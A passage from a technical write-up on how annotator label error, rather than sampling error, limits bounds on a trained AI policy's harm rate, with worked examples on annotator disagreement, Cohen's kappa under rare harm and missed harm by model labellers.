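and the last part is label error. If γ bounds the growth in L − C and η bounds the growth in H − L, the combined bound becomes

H₁ − H₀ ≤ −F + γ + η + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

More labels can reduce the uncertainty in γ, but not η. A constant label error cancels in the comparison, as a constant proxy-target gap does, but a bound on the trained policy's harm rate alone must account for all of H − L.

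Label error becomes larger than sampling error at surprisingly small sample sizes. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) had two people label the same 1,050 pairs of prompts and responses. They agreed on 92.6% of the pairs, but one marked 161 as harmful and the other 103, which gives a harm rate of 15.3% or 9.8%. The figures imply that both marked 93 pairs and at least one marked 171, so the rate would be 8.9% if a pair counted as harmful only when both marked it, and 16.3% if one was enough.

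The two annotators' rates differ by 5.5 points. At a harm rate of 12%, the exact 95% margin for sampling error falls below 5.5 points with about 150 labels. With more labels than that, the choice of annotator can change the measured rate more than the choice of responses.

Label error also dominates when harm is rarer than the annotators' mistakes. Suppose annotators mislabel 7% of harmful responses and 7% of harmless ones. If half of the responses are harmful, Cohen's κ between the labels and the truth is 0.86, which looks excellent. If only 1% are harmful, the same annotators mark 7.9% as harmful, κ falls to 0.20, and about 88% of the responses marked harmful are actually harmless.

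A high κ on a deliberately balanced sample is therefore weak evidence about rare harm. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a κ of 0.86 between an automated judge and one human annotator, on 185 responses that included extra unsafe ones. This supports using the judge where unsafe answers are common, but doesn't show how well it would perform on a policy that gives one harmful response in a thousand.

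If annotators mark harmless responses as harmful, the limit on H is too high and a safe policy may fail its test. If they miss harm, the limit is too low and an unsafe policy may pass. Missed harm is a particular concern when another model supplies the labels. Suppose 3% of a policy's responses are harmful but pass the classifier, and the labelling model marks only one in ten of them as harmful. Even with unlimited labels, the correction would be 0.3 percentage points instead of 3. That catch rate is realistic, since it matches the frontier models' result on Jev's confident misses.

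For the same reason, a statistically significant result from a reference judge can still be wrong about harm. In Lee and colleagues' proposed protocol, a reward passes the training stage if the whole 95% interval for the change in passed harm lies below zero. They calculate the interval by resampling prompts, which accounts for sampling error but not for a change in the reference judge's mistakes.

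Developers can correct for label error in the same way as they correct the score. They average the ordinary labels over the full labelled set, ask a panel of experts to re-examine a random part of it, and add the panel's average correction. But with only 100 re-examined responses, the Hoeffding margin for this second correction is 0.24, so the panel's labels are of little use without the same variance-based methods.
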